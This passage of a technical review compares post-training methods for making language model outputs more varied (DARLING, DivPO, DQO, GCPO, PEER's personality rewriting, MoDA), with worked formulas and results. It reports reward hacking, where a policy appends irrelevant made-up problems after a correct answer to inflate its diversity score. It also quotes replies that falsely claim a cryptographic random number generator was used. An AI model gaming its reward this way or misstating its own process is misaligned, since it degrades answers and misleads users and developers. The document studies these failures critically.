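The paper's text gives the larger model's gain in pass@1 as 1.9 points, but the gains it lists for individual benchmarks average 3.9 points. The gains at 128 attempts are large for both models, and largest on the hardest benchmark. However, three of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and drawing 256 solutions per problem reduces sampling noise without making the problems more representative.

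These results are stronger evidence of a lasting change than those for DRA and MMR. The carmaker Li Auto has since used the same product of quality and variety to train an image-and-text model, in the later part of its first reinforcement learning stage (*MindGPT-4ov*, 2025).

To see whether the classifier was necessary, Li and colleagues replaced it with a count of four-word sequences that occur in no other response in the group. On open-ended prompts, quality was about the same as with the classifier, but the number of distinct answers fell from 5.49 to 3.59. In mathematics, first-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, below that of ordinary GRPO. The policy made its responses differ in an easier way, by following the final answer with remarks on how hard the problem was and what it had learned from solving it, or with text in another language.

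### DivPO: choosing unusual preference pairs

Lanchantin and colleagues pursue the same goal with preference pairs in DivPO, published eight months before DARLING. Ordinary DPO often pairs the best response in a sample with the worst. DivPO instead selects a band of high-scoring responses and a band of low-scoring ones, then uses the most unusual high scorer as the preferred response and the most typical low scorer as the rejected one. The width of each band, ρ, is a percentage of the range between the highest and lowest scores. When ρ is 0, DivPO is the same as ordinary DPO.

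A response can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare in the sample, or because another language model picks it out as unusual. Being unusual helps only the responses that score high. In the original group of four replies about the friend, the severance reply would be the only one in the low band, however wide the band was, so DivPO would train the model to avoid it.

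In the first test, the model had to generate random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Among 10,000 outputs, an average of 24% of these details were unique before training. The figure fell to 9% after DPO on freshly generated responses but rose to 54% with DivPO, at nearly the same quality score.

In the second test, the model had to list five keywords for a story with a given title. With a ρ of 30%, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, and their quality was 6.4% lower. The effect on stories was smaller. When the untrained Llama model expanded the keywords into paragraph-long stories, DivPO's keywords led to 15% more unique words than DPO's. The abstract describes the 74.6% increase in keyword variety as an increase in story diversity.

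### DQO: variety as volume

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) treat variety as a property of a whole group of responses in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. Their method, DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), turns each response into an embedding vector of length 1 and puts the similarities between these vectors into a matrix L. The determinant of L is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. The volume is zero if two vectors point the same way, because the shape is then flat, and 1 if all the vectors are at right angles to each other.

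For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.96 when s is 0.2.

A volume can detect clusters that average distance misses. Suppose four responses consist of two pairs of copies, and the pairs have nothing in common. Their mean distance is 0.67, the same as for four different responses that all have a similarity of one third to each other. The determinant is 0 for the first set and 0.59 for the second.

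DQO looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σ r(x, yᵢ) + w · log det(L)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the sum runs over the group and w is the weight of variety. When w equals β, the ideal probability of a group is proportional to the squared volume spanned by its vectors after each has been stretched according to its reward and its probability under the reference policy. Good responses have long vectors and different ones point in different directions, so both increase the volume. A language model can't reach this ideal exactly, because it draws each response without seeing the others and so can't deliberately follow one idea with another.

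The logarithm falls without limit as two responses become identical, so a single pair of copies could outweigh every reward in the group. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix I to L, which changes the determinant for two responses to 4 − s².

| Similarity | det(L) | log det(L) | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | −∞ | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | −1.66 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | −0.04 | 1.38 |

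This keeps the term within bounds but greatly reduces the reward for variety. Lowering the similarity from 0.9 to 0.2 raises the term by 1.62 with the original formula and by only 0.22 with the modified one. Adding a tenth of the identity matrix instead gives an increase of 1.07. When the researchers tried this smaller addition on instructions, the responses shared very little wording, but their average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

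### Who gets the credit for variety?

In the plain version of DQO, all replies in a group receive the same variety reward because they share one determinant. If three replies are copies and the fourth is unrelated, log det(L + I) is 2.08, and each reply receives 2.08. Over many groups, the unusual reply still earns a higher average reward because it tends to appear in groups with larger determinants, but this signal is noisy. GRPO removes the signal when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

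Chen and colleagues solve this by crediting each reply with the drop in log det(L + I) when that reply is left out. The unrelated reply then gets 0.69 and each copy gets 0.29. They show that this estimate is correct on average and varies less.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* that this rule gives copies too little credit because each one reduces the credit the others receive. The three copies together add 1.39 to the logarithm, but their separate credits total only 0.86. Their method, GCPO, averages each reply's contribution over every order in which the replies could be added to the group, which gives each copy 0.46. The smaller credit under the original rule is arguably correct, though, because the group would lose little if any one copy were removed.

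GCPO also multiplies each embedding by the response's reward, so wrong answers add no volume, and it divides a fixed total reward among the correct ones. On five mathematics benchmarks, a small Qwen model averaged 35.3% with GCPO and 32.9% with DQO. The comparison doesn't show which change produced the higher score.

### What DQO achieved

The researchers first trained a model to recommend a city to visit, then collected 100 answers from it. After GRPO, 97 of the answers were Tokyo and three were New York. With average distance as the variety term, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 answers, the kind of clustering that the theory predicts. With the determinant, the answers included 11 cities, led by Budapest with 45. The effective number of cities was 1.1 for GRPO, 3.0 for average distance and 4.6 for the determinant.

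The main experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and sampled responses in groups of four. The next table gives results for Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, and for GSM8K. Varied wording is the proportion of unique four-word sequences across ten responses. Quality on Dolly is a reward model's score.

| Method | Dolly: varied wording | One response | Best of ten | GSM8K: varied wording | Pass@10 |
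|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO or GRPO) | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 87.9% |
| GRPO, reward for improbable responses | 0.70 | 5.86 | 8.50 | 0.86 | 80.4% |
| GRPO, entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 | 0.38 | 92.6% |
| DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 | 0.42 | 91.2% |

Only DQO did well on both tasks, though it didn't get the best score on every measure. On GSM8K it solved 76.3% of problems on the first attempt, close to GRPO's 76.8%. Raising the weight on variety from 1 to 5 improved its results to 77.7% on the first attempt and 93.3% within ten. The extra computation added almost no training time.

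Most of these measures count words, although Chen and colleagues criticise earlier methods for promoting only superficial variety. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare groups of responses, and it rated DQO's as more varied. In a small check, people agreed on 17 of 18 prompts and split evenly on the other.

### A correct answer, then irrelevant text

DQO failed badly when Chen and colleagues used it to train a policy on GSM8K with a reward for correctness alone. The policy learned to solve the problem first, which earned the reward, and then add irrelevant text to make its responses look different.

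In one problem, the model had to work out how many coins Gretchen had, given 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver ones. It correctly answered 110, then wrote a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five and began to solve it. The answer check covered only the final answer to the original problem, but the encoder processed the entire response. Each irrelevant continuation therefore moved the embedding in a new direction without risking a lower reward.

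The researchers tried to prevent this by multiplying the variety term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, which would lower the reward for unrelated text. The policy then learned to write irrelevant text that resembled the prompt. For example, one prompt asked how many hours Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to over five days. The policy correctly answered five, then made up and solved another problem about how long Bobby must walk his dog after its meals.

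Rewarding variety only in correct answers would not have helped, because these answers were correct. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a method with that restriction and a cap on the variety reward, on the grounds that variety is much easier to achieve than a correct answer. The cap would limit the reward for padding but not remove the incentive to pad. A penalty for excessive length, which *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) combines with a quality gate, addresses the problem more directly.

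DARLING's mathematics runs also used a correctness-only reward, and Li and colleagues describe this kind of padding only for the version that counted word sequences. Their classifier learned to compare solution strategies, so an unrelated question at the end should affect it less than it would a general encoder. But they tested the classifier only on solutions without padding.

### Does a reward model solve the problem?

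Chen and colleagues report that the padding doesn't occur when a reward model scores the whole response, and they used one for all their main results, even on GSM8K. They acknowledge that relying on a reward model limits the method, since developers often train reasoning models with correctness checks alone.

A reward model discourages padding only if it lowers the quality score by more than the padding raises the variety credit. With groups of four and a weight of 1, a reply gets a variety credit of 0.22 if it matches the other three and 0.69 if it has nothing in common with them. Padding could therefore raise the credit by as much as 0.47, on a scale where the best quality scores are about 1. The reward model in these experiments evidently penalised irrelevant questions heavily enough to outweigh that gain, but one that barely penalised a few extra sentences might not prevent padding.

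The reported quality scores are also poor evidence that the policy found no other weakness to exploit. For instructions, summaries and stories, Chen and colleagues measured quality with the same kind of learned score they used as the training reward, so a policy that exploited the reward model would appear to have improved. Accuracy on GSM8K, which is an independent check, held up.

He and colleagues give reasons to expect exploitation elsewhere. Learned image rewards are accurate only on pictures like those they were trained on, and generators can raise their scores with extreme colours or visual noise while real quality falls. Variety often collapses at the same time. A variety term could make exploitation of such a reward worse, because it rewards the policy for moving away from its usual output, towards responses the reward model has never seen.

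DARLING's published examples show milder signs of this, even though a reward model scored each full response. One user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said no explanation was needed. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, and gave several lines of reasons each time. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy replies as meaningfully different because the reasons differ.

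Another prompt asked for a number between 1 and 100. Before training, the model always chose 53, and afterward it chose 53 in two of four attempts. In three of the four replies, including both 53s, it claimed that the number came from a cryptographic random number generator, which it had presumably not used. These replies are more varied than the originals and apparently scored well enough in training, despite the repeated answer and the probably false claims about its source.

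A second reward model could help detect such cases. In experiments with images, He and colleagues compared the training reward's ranking of each image with the rankings from two other rewards, and applied a KL penalty only where the training reward was unusually favourable. Penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent exploitation. Neither DARLING nor DQO includes a comparable check.

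## Rewriting training dialogues by personality

The methods so far mostly change the reward, but the range of styles in the training data also matters. For example, the Olmo 3 Think model lost most of its variety when it learned from two similar teachers. PEER's developers met a version of this problem when they tried to enlarge their dataset, which had only about 11,000 labels from annotators. A cheap way to get more examples is to have a language model rewrite dialogues that already have labels.

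*COMPEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the PEER paper, reports that plain rewriting did not make its models more accurate. The rewritten dialogues often converged on a single style, probably that of the rewriting model.

This drift also made some of the labels wrong. Suppose a seeker writes, "I lost my job today and I feel useless," and the supporter answers, "What a horrible day. Losing a job doesn't make you useless." The label records that comfort was the right strategy. A brisk rewriting model might turn the answer into "Update your CV tonight and apply to three firms tomorrow." The reply is now a suggestion but is still labeled as comfort, so a reward model trained on the pair learns to treat suggestions as comfort.

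### From personality scores to a rewritten dialogue

Personality-conditioned rewriting gives the rewriting model a specific style to follow. It has five steps.

1. GPT-4o reads a dialogue and scores a speaker's communication style from 0 to 10 on the four DISC traits: dominance (direct and decisive), influence (lively and humorous), steadiness (patient and soothing) and compliance (precise and structured).
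2. K-means clustering sorts the resulting profiles into K groups. The algorithm assigns each profile to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers chose K by the "elbow" method, which stops adding groups once another one hardly reduces the distances between profiles and centres.
3. For each dialogue, the software draws a random profile from the same cluster as the original.
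4. A language model rewrites the dialogue sentence by sentence in the new style, with instructions to preserve each sentence's core meaning and emotion.
5. Another prompt compares the new dialogue with the original. The pipeline discards it if the meaning has changed, the turns don't follow from one another, or the text contains stray notes or obvious signs of machine writing.

Drawing the profile from the same cluster limits how much the style can change. In the scoring prompt, people with high steadiness soothe emotions before addressing problems, while people with low steadiness go directly to solutions. This closely matches the difference between two of the support strategies. If the supporter in the example scored 8 for steadiness, a profile from the same cluster might score 7 or 9, and the reply would probably still be comforting. A profile from a distant cluster might score 2 and produce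 the advice about the CV. Reusing the original profile would be even safer but add little variety.

Sampling within clusters also keeps the overall mix of styles about the same. In a cluster of 500 dialogues, the software draws each profile once on average. The method therefore pairs existing styles with different conversations rather than adding new styles, and it prevents the rewriting model from replacing them all with its own.

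The filter leaves one gap, because it checks the meaning of the dialogue but not whether the strategy label still fits.

DISC has a weak scientific reputation. It is based on four patterns of behaviour that the psychologist William Moulton Marston described in his 1928 book *Emotions of Normal People*. Marston did not design a test for them, but others later turned them into commercial questionnaires that are popular in workplace training. Academic psychologists generally prefer the Big Five traits, which have much more research behind them, and critics say there is little independent evidence that DISC profiles predict behaviour.

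PEER depends less on the theory than an employer would, because its scores only need to describe how someone writes in one conversation. But a short exchange gives GPT-4o little evidence, and a supporter who isn't usually patient may sound patient because the seeker is upset.

### What the ablation tested

Wang and colleagues tested the rewriting on UnifiReward, their reward model. The table shows the share of faulty reasoning steps the model detected and how often it matched the annotators' four-way choice between two replies. The latest version of the test has 563 samples.

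| Training data | Faulty history analyses detected | Faulty emotional inferences detected | Faulty strategy choices detected | Reply accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 55.46% | 21.50% | 25.15% | 53.84% |
| Plain rewriting | 30.25% | 13.00% | 21.43% | 51.05% |
| Personality rewriting | 67.23% | 30.00% | 42.86% | 62.15% |

Personality rewriting improved every measure. A combined score that also penalises false alarms on strategy rose from 75.8 to 79.2, so the model was not simply marking more steps as wrong. Plain rewriting hurt the detection of faulty history analyses more than any other measure. Its effect on reply accuracy could be due to chance, because each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points.

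In the first version of the paper, which used an older base model, personality rewriting improved the detection of faulty steps by similar amounts. But it raised reply accuracy only from 59.9% to 61.2%, well within the margin of error. That version also included a control that repeated the original dialogues unchanged. Repetition alone raised the detection of faulty strategy choices from 32% to 42%, close to the 45% for personality rewriting, though it lowered reply accuracy to 53%. Some of the improvement on strategy may therefore come from more training on the same labels. The latest version omits this control.

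The ablation measures the reward model's accuracy, not the variety of the chatbot's replies. The paper compares chatbots trained with and without reinforcement learning and the redundancy penalty, but it never varies the rewriting, so the rewriting's effect on output variety is unknown. A more accurate reward model could increase variety by scoring good but unusual replies fairly, or reduce it by making training favour the best kind of reply more consistently.

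The researchers also had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 grade the rewritten dialogues from 0 to 3. The averages were at least 2.95 for preserving meaning and at least 2.81 for matching the assigned personality. Each grade covers a single dialogue, so the averages don't measure whether the whole set kept a range of styles.

### Persona collapse in advice

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, July 2026) provides more direct evidence that rewriting can change what a reply does. It uses "persona" to mean the approach of a single reply, which a good adviser would change to suit the situation. A language model scores each reply on two scales. One runs from challenging to soothing, and the other measures whether the reply helps the person see the situation realistically and make their own decision. Together the scores give five personas, shown here with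 invented replies to someone who says, "I got fired for being late again. My boss is so unfair."

| Persona | Approach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | Supportive and realistic | "That's a hard blow. What has been making the mornings so difficult?" |
| Stoic | Challenging and realistic | "The lateness was your part in this. What will you change before the next job?" |
| Technician | Neutral and practical | "Ask for the date of your final pay in writing." |
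| Enabler | Comforting but unhelpful | "You did nothing wrong. Your boss is awful." |
| Doomer | Harsh and unhelpful | "You'll lose the next job too." |

The researchers took 1,280 Reddit posts and compared highly rated human replies with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025. Between 91% and nearly 100% of the models' replies had the Healer persona, compared with 46% of the human ones. The effective number of personas was 3.9 for people and between 1.0 and 1.5 for the models. The size of the gap depends on the judge. With Gemma-4-31B, the Healer share was 55% to 79% for the models and 14% for people.

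Each model gave one reply per post, so this is a loss of variety across prompts. It seems to arise at about the same point in training as the losses Karouzos and colleagues measured. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the Healer share rose from 27% in the base model to 70% after supervised fine-tuning and 78% after DPO, then fell to 74% after reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning Olmo 3 Instruct on the human replies restored the range of personas but made the advice worse. The effective number of personas rose from 2.3 to between 4.1 and 4.4, about the human level. But the fine-tuned models gave a Doomer reply 57% to 68% of the time when the human reply was Stoic. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each fine-tuned model's replies above Instruct's only about a quarter of the time.

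### What happened when a model rewrote the advice

One possible remedy is to have a more polished model improve the wording of the fine-tuned model's replies while keeping their approach. Kumar and colleagues used Instruct to rewrite replies from one of the fine-tuned models, prompting it to change the register but preserve the verdict, stance and depth. They then compared the personas in 15,705 pairs of original and rewritten replies.

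The wording changed as intended. Reddit's verdict abbreviations disappeared, and the share of replies with words in capitals fell from 28% to 5%. The median length rose from 51 to 116 words. But only 36.5% of the replies kept their persona. The persona changed to Healer in 38% of the Stoic replies and 34% of the Doomer replies, and to Stoic in another 25% of the Doomer replies.

Some of these changes may be labelling errors. In a separate check, pairs of judges that read the same replies agreed on the persona only 51% to 69% of the time. Still, the shift of Stoic replies towards Healer fits the drift that PEER's developers described, because Healer is Instruct's default persona.

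Kumar and colleagues caution that the audit does not show that rewriting is useless. A Doomer reply that becomes Stoic or Healer has improved, and rewriting could still be a good way to produce candidate replies for training. The audit also didn't test PEER's remedy, because the audit's prompt told the model what to preserve but named no target style, whereas PEER supplies a profile and filters the results. The audit does suggest that telling the model to preserve the stance is not enough by itself.

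### Taking the approach but not the words

The study's own fix uses human replies to choose which approach to teach, but the model writes the advice. For each situation, Instruct wrote three ordinary replies and three guided by a reconstruction of how the human adviser might have read the situation, rather than the human reply itself. Gemma-4-31B compared all six with the human reply on the two scales, and the researchers fine-tuned Instruct on the closest reply for each of 1,825 situations. They then trained the model with GRPO, using as the reward quality ratings that Gemma gave without seeing the human reply.

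"Fit" in the table is the share of replies whose persona matched the constructive version of the human persona, with Enabler counted as Healer and Doomer as Stoic. "Pushback" means the reply makes a challenge central without contempt. A judge decided beforehand which situations warranted it. The figures are averages of two judges' results.

| Training | Fit | Pushback when warranted | Pushback when unwarranted |
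|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, unchanged | 23.6% | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on human replies | 12.5% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Fine-tuning on a random guided reply | 30.2% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the closest reply | 32.6% | 39.5% | 4.5% |
| GRPO for quality only | 31.4% | 28.6% | 2.8% |
| Closest reply, then GRPO for quality | 40.7% | 51.0% | 6.4% |

The two-stage method pushed back nearly as often as the human-trained model when a challenge was warranted, and about half as often as that model when it wasn't. Most of the first stage's benefit came from the guidance, since a random guided reply did nearly as well as the closest one. The second stage shows that reinforcement learning against a judge's scores doesn't always make a model's approach uniform, although fit doesn't measure whether repeated replies to one person stayed varied.

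In a second human study, 159 raters compared the two-stage model with Instruct. They preferred each model about equally often for immediate advice, and ranked the two-stage model higher for long-term help 56% of the time. They also rated its replies 0.21 points more harmful on a seven-point scale, whereas the language-model judges had rated them less harmful. Neither study followed people who received the advice.

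Training on model-written text also preserved other abilities. Fine-tuning on human replies lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 18 percentage points, while none of the versions trained on model-written replies lost more than two.

### A rewriting agent with a reward for variety

That advantage is why some developers rewrite training data. A model trained on text it would rarely produce may forget other skills, and rewriting the text in the model's own style reduces the mismatch. But a fixed rewriting prompt tends to give every example the same template. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026), by a different team from PEER's, uses reinforcement learning to train a rewriting agent that avoids both problems.

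The agent reads a mathematics problem with its solution and writes ten alternative solutions. A program checks each final answer, and DeepSeek-V3.2 then checks the reasoning. A rewrite that fails either check gets no reward. One that passes gets

1 + a · (typicality) + b · (contribution to variety)

where a and b are weights. Typicality is higher for rewrites that the original model would be more likely to produce from the question alone. It deliberately rewards the kind of familiar text that human judges also seem to prefer, so the variety term has to work against it.

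A rewrite's contribution to variety is the average distance between all the valid rewrites, minus the average when that rewrite is left out. With m valid rewrites, this equals

(2/m) · (its mean distance from the others − the mean distance among the others)

and a negative result counts as zero. The distance between two rewrites is half of one minus their embedding similarity. Suppose three of four rewrites have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and the fourth has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. The distances are 0.05 and 0.35, so the fourth rewrite earns (2/4) · (0.35 − 0.05) = 0.15 and the other three earn nothing.

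This formula rewards rewrites that stand out from the rest, not variety across the group. Four rewrites that all differ equally from one another would each earn zero, the same as four identical copies. The reward also shrinks as the group grows. In a group of nine similar rewrites and one unusual one, the unusual one would earn only 0.06, while typicality can range from 0 to 1.

The researchers used the agent to rewrite 50,000 solutions, keeping the original wherever a rewrite failed the checks, and fine-tuned small models on the results. The next table gives average scores for Llama-3.2-3B.

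| Training data | Mathematics | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| Original solutions | 21.8 | 37.3 |
| Rewrites from a fixed prompt | 19.8 | 40.3 |
| Rewrites from the agent | 21.1 | 43.2 |
| Rewrites from the agent, no variety reward | 20.2 | 40.9 |

The variety reward helped on both measures, but these test accuracy and forgetting, not whether the rewrites, or the answers of the models trained on them, became more varied. The final dataset also contains only one version of each problem's solution, so any variety would have to appear across problems.

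The checks could be more useful to PEER than the variety reward. PEER could close the gap in its filter by having a model identify the strategy in each rewritten reply, and keeping the original dialogue whenever the strategy no longer matches the label.

### Can instructions still bring out another view?

Personality rewriting assumes that a language model can depart from its default style when the prompt describes another. Research on contested values suggests that post-training can weaken a similar ability. Dierking and colleagues, whose October 2026 experiments with one-sided training data were discussed earlier, distinguish two effects. "Default collapse" means that a model nearly always takes one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. "Steerability loss" means that it becomes worse at taking another perspective when told to. A model can have default collapse without steerability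 loss, in which case a user who knows to ask for another view can still get it.

Their questions come from CDEval, a dataset based on the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model towards each side of each dimension, for twelve runs per model. A question counted as steerable only if the model would take either side when instructed.

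With enough supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3.1's steerability fell almost to zero. Most of the failures were the recognition failures described earlier, which the researchers call "can't" failures. In a "won't" failure, the model recognises the right answer but still doesn't choose it when told to. The brief training on recognition raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90% on new questions. But the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so some of the recovery in steerability may just be transfer from one task to the other.

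Kumar and colleagues found something closer to a "won't" failure in Olmo 3 Instruct. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, taken after the model read a situation but before it replied. The classifier identified 75% of the cases that called for a Stoic reply, but the model gave a Stoic reply in only 5% of them. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information, since a classifier given only the input embeddings did nearly as well overall. The difference from Llama may come from the training. Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained their models on one side of every question, which is much more extreme than ordinary post-training. Their result is a warning about heavily one-sided data, but it doesn't show that a typical rewriting model couldn't follow a DISC profile.

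Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse during reinforcement learning. The developer specifies a target share q(s) for each perspective s, and training subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model's actual shares differ from the target. If κ is the weight of this penalty and β is the usual KL coefficient, the best policy expresses each perspective in proportion to

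p(s)^(β/(β+κ)) · q(s)^(κ/(β+κ))

where p(s) is the share it would have had without the penalty. In the earlier example, 60% of judges preferred answer A, and ordinary training with a β of 0.1 led to a policy that gave A 98% of the time. With a target of 60%, a κ of 0.1 lowers that share to 90%, and a κ of 0.9 lowers it to 68%. Within each perspective, the policy still favours the same responses as before, so the penalty does nothing for variety of wording or argument on one side.

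The practical version, stance-distribution matching, has a language model rate the stance of each response. In two preliminary tests, it moved the stances on one dimension closer to the target while training increased the reward on another dimension. To avoid sampling many responses to every prompt, it compares the target with the stances pooled over all relevant prompts. Dierking and colleagues argue that this suits real use because the overall balance matters more there than variation between repeated answers. But a model could meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest, so a user who regenerated a response would see the same view each time.

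## Training one model to answer in several roles: MoDA

MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment) aims to increase the variation between repeated answers to one prompt, which stance-distribution matching leaves alone. *Forty Shades of Blue*, published by University of Washington researchers in September 2026, trains a single model with six short system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message), from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". During training, the model answers each user's prompt once in each role, and the reward favours answers that are good enough and unlike the other five. After training, a user can request one answer per role, or leave the role out to get a single answer.

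The idea comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn to behave differently by competing. In MoDA, the agents are one network given different instructions. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* trains a model to reason from the perspectives of people with a stake in the question. MoDA instead identifies its roles only by number, so that nobody has to decide in advance which perspectives are useful.

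### How a number acquires a meaning

Before training, a role prompt such as "You are role 3" does little to vary a model's answers. When the researchers gave the role prompts to Qwen3-8B before training, the mean embedding distance between its answers was 0.145, compared with 0.132 without them. Suppose that role 3 happens to compare time to a debt collector while the other roles write about rivers. Rewarding that comparison makes it more likely under role 3, but probably under the other roles too, because they all share the same weights. The roles' answers become more distinct only if the model learns to use the role number.

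Numbered labels can work well when they have a meaning from the start. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, labelled each fine-tuning example by the search algorithm or teacher model that produced it, then drew half of the trained model's attempts under each label. If the two modes solve a problem with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

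1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/2) · (1 − p₂)^(k/2)

If one mode solves a problem 40% of the time and the other never does, splitting four attempts evenly between them solves it 64% of the time, compared with 59% if each attempt picks a mode at random. The real advantage can be larger, because a model trained without labels tended to favour one algorithm on any given problem, even when both were equally common in its training data. Mode-conditioning can also mean training a separate model for each mode. With mode-conditioning, Qwen2.5-7B did as well in 256 attempts as it did in 1,024 with ordinary training.

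### The reward and the quality gate

MoDA's reward for an answer is

r = Q + 100 · g · d + penalties

Q is the quality reward, g is a quality gate that equals 1 or 0, and d is the distance to the nearest other answer in the group:

d = the smallest value of (1 − embedding similarity)/2

The gate adapts to each prompt. Before training, the reference policy writes five answers to the prompt and a reward model scores them. From the lowest, average and highest scores, MoDA calculates

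τ = lowest + α · (highest − average)

σ = γ · (average − lowest + ε)

Q = μ · tanh((s − τ)/σ)

where s is the new answer's score, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The gate opens if s is at least τ.

Suppose the five scores are 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10. The developers don't report α or γ, so this example sets α to 0.5, and γ and μ to 1. The threshold τ is then 4, and σ is also 4. On an easier prompt with scores of 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10, the threshold is 8.5. A new answer that scores 5 would pass only on the first prompt. A single threshold for all prompts would either reject nearly every answer to the hard ones or accept poor answers to the easy ones.

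The formula can set a low threshold, though. When the five scores are spread evenly around their average, the threshold reaches that average only if α is 1. One bad reference answer also lowers the threshold a lot. If the lowest score had been −3 instead of 2, the threshold would have been −0.5.

The penalties reduce the reward for answers that are longer than 512 tokens, are in the wrong language, or have formatting faults such as mentioning the role. Switching languages, for instance, changes an answer's embedding without adding an idea.

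The next table shows the reward for the earlier example of the friend who lost her job, with a threshold of 4. Four roles suggest dinner, one suggests checking severance pay, and one says she must have deserved it. Any two dinner replies have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have 0.3.

| Reply | Score | Quality reward | Distance to nearest | Diversity reward | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
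| Dinner (four replies) | 8 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 10 | 10.8 | −0.21 |
| Severance pay | 5 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 35 | 35.2 | +2.07 |
| She deserved it | 3 | −0.24 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.2 | −1.24 |

The gate blocks the insult, which DARLING's product of quality and variety only narrowly suppressed. But once an answer passes the gate, its quality hardly matters. Training strongly reinforces the severance reply, although it scores below the reference policy's average of 6, and slightly suppresses the dinner replies that score 8. The gate is therefore almost the only protection for quality, and a small error in the reward model's score can reverse the update. If the severance reply had scored 3.9, it would have lost all 35 points of its diversity reward.

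### Why the nearest answer and not the average?

Scoring diversity by average distance can reward an answer for joining a second cluster. Suppose five of six answers compare time to a river and have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, while the sixth compares it to a debt collector and has a similarity of 0.1 to the rest. The table shows the diversity score of one river answer before and after a change.

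| What the river answer does | Average distance | Nearest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stays a river | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Becomes a second debt collector | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Becomes a new idea, unlike all the others | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Copying the outlier earns most of the reward for a new idea when the reward uses average distance, so the policy could settle into two clusters. Nearest distance gives no extra reward for copying. DQO's determinant also detects such clusters, but it needs a calculation over the whole group.

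The rule works less well for prompts with fewer than six good answers. If only two answers are sensible, at least one must appear twice, and the copies lose nearly all their diversity reward even though they are correct. A strange answer that barely passes the gate would then earn a higher reward.

GRPO also weakens this reward, much as Gao and colleagues found with other diversity bonuses, though they did not test MoDA. With a weight of 100 on distance, the remaining signal is still strong.

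### Results on Qwen3-8B

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 open-ended prompts from Infinite-Chat, the collection behind *Artificial Hivemind*, and 8,000 general instructions. They compared MoDA with DivPO and DARLING, sampling ten answers per prompt. The first three measures in the table use 100 held-out Infinite-Chat prompts, and the last uses NoveltyBench.

| Model | Mean embedding distance | Effective number of answers | Discriminator score | NoveltyBench utility |
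|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 1.83 | 0.400 | 4.58 |
| DARLING, same training prompts | 0.203 | 2.33 | 0.430 | 5.24 |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 2.86 | 0.410 | 4.87 |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 4.40 | 0.472 | 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.136 | 1.85 | 0.400 | 4.90 |
| DivPO, reasoning on | 0.200 | 2.20 | 0.414 | 5.06 |
| MoDA, reasoning on | 0.909 | 9.04 | 0.600 | 3.39 |

With written reasoning turned off, MoDA's answers varied much more than DivPO's by both embedding measures. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, MoDA gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original model and 16 for a prompting method that adds random text. MoDA used only six roles, so answers must also have varied within roles.

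The first two columns are weak evidence on their own because both come from sentence embeddings, and training directly rewarded embedding distance. The discriminator, a small classifier trained on labels from an entailment model, is more independent, although its inputs are also sentence embeddings, from a different encoder. Its score rose from 0.400 to 0.472. On Llama-3.1-8B, MoDA raised embedding distance averaged over four tasks from 0.312 to 0.390, but the average discriminator score stayed at 0.464.

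The best independent check is utility, a measure from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark's human-trained classifier treats two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from the other. Utility is a weighted average of the ten answers' quality scores. An answer equivalent to an earlier one counts as zero, and later answers have less weight. MoDA scores 5.47, clearly above the original model's 4.58 but only slightly above DARLING's 5.24. The reward models used for training and for this score both belong to the Skywork family, so they may share some mistakes.

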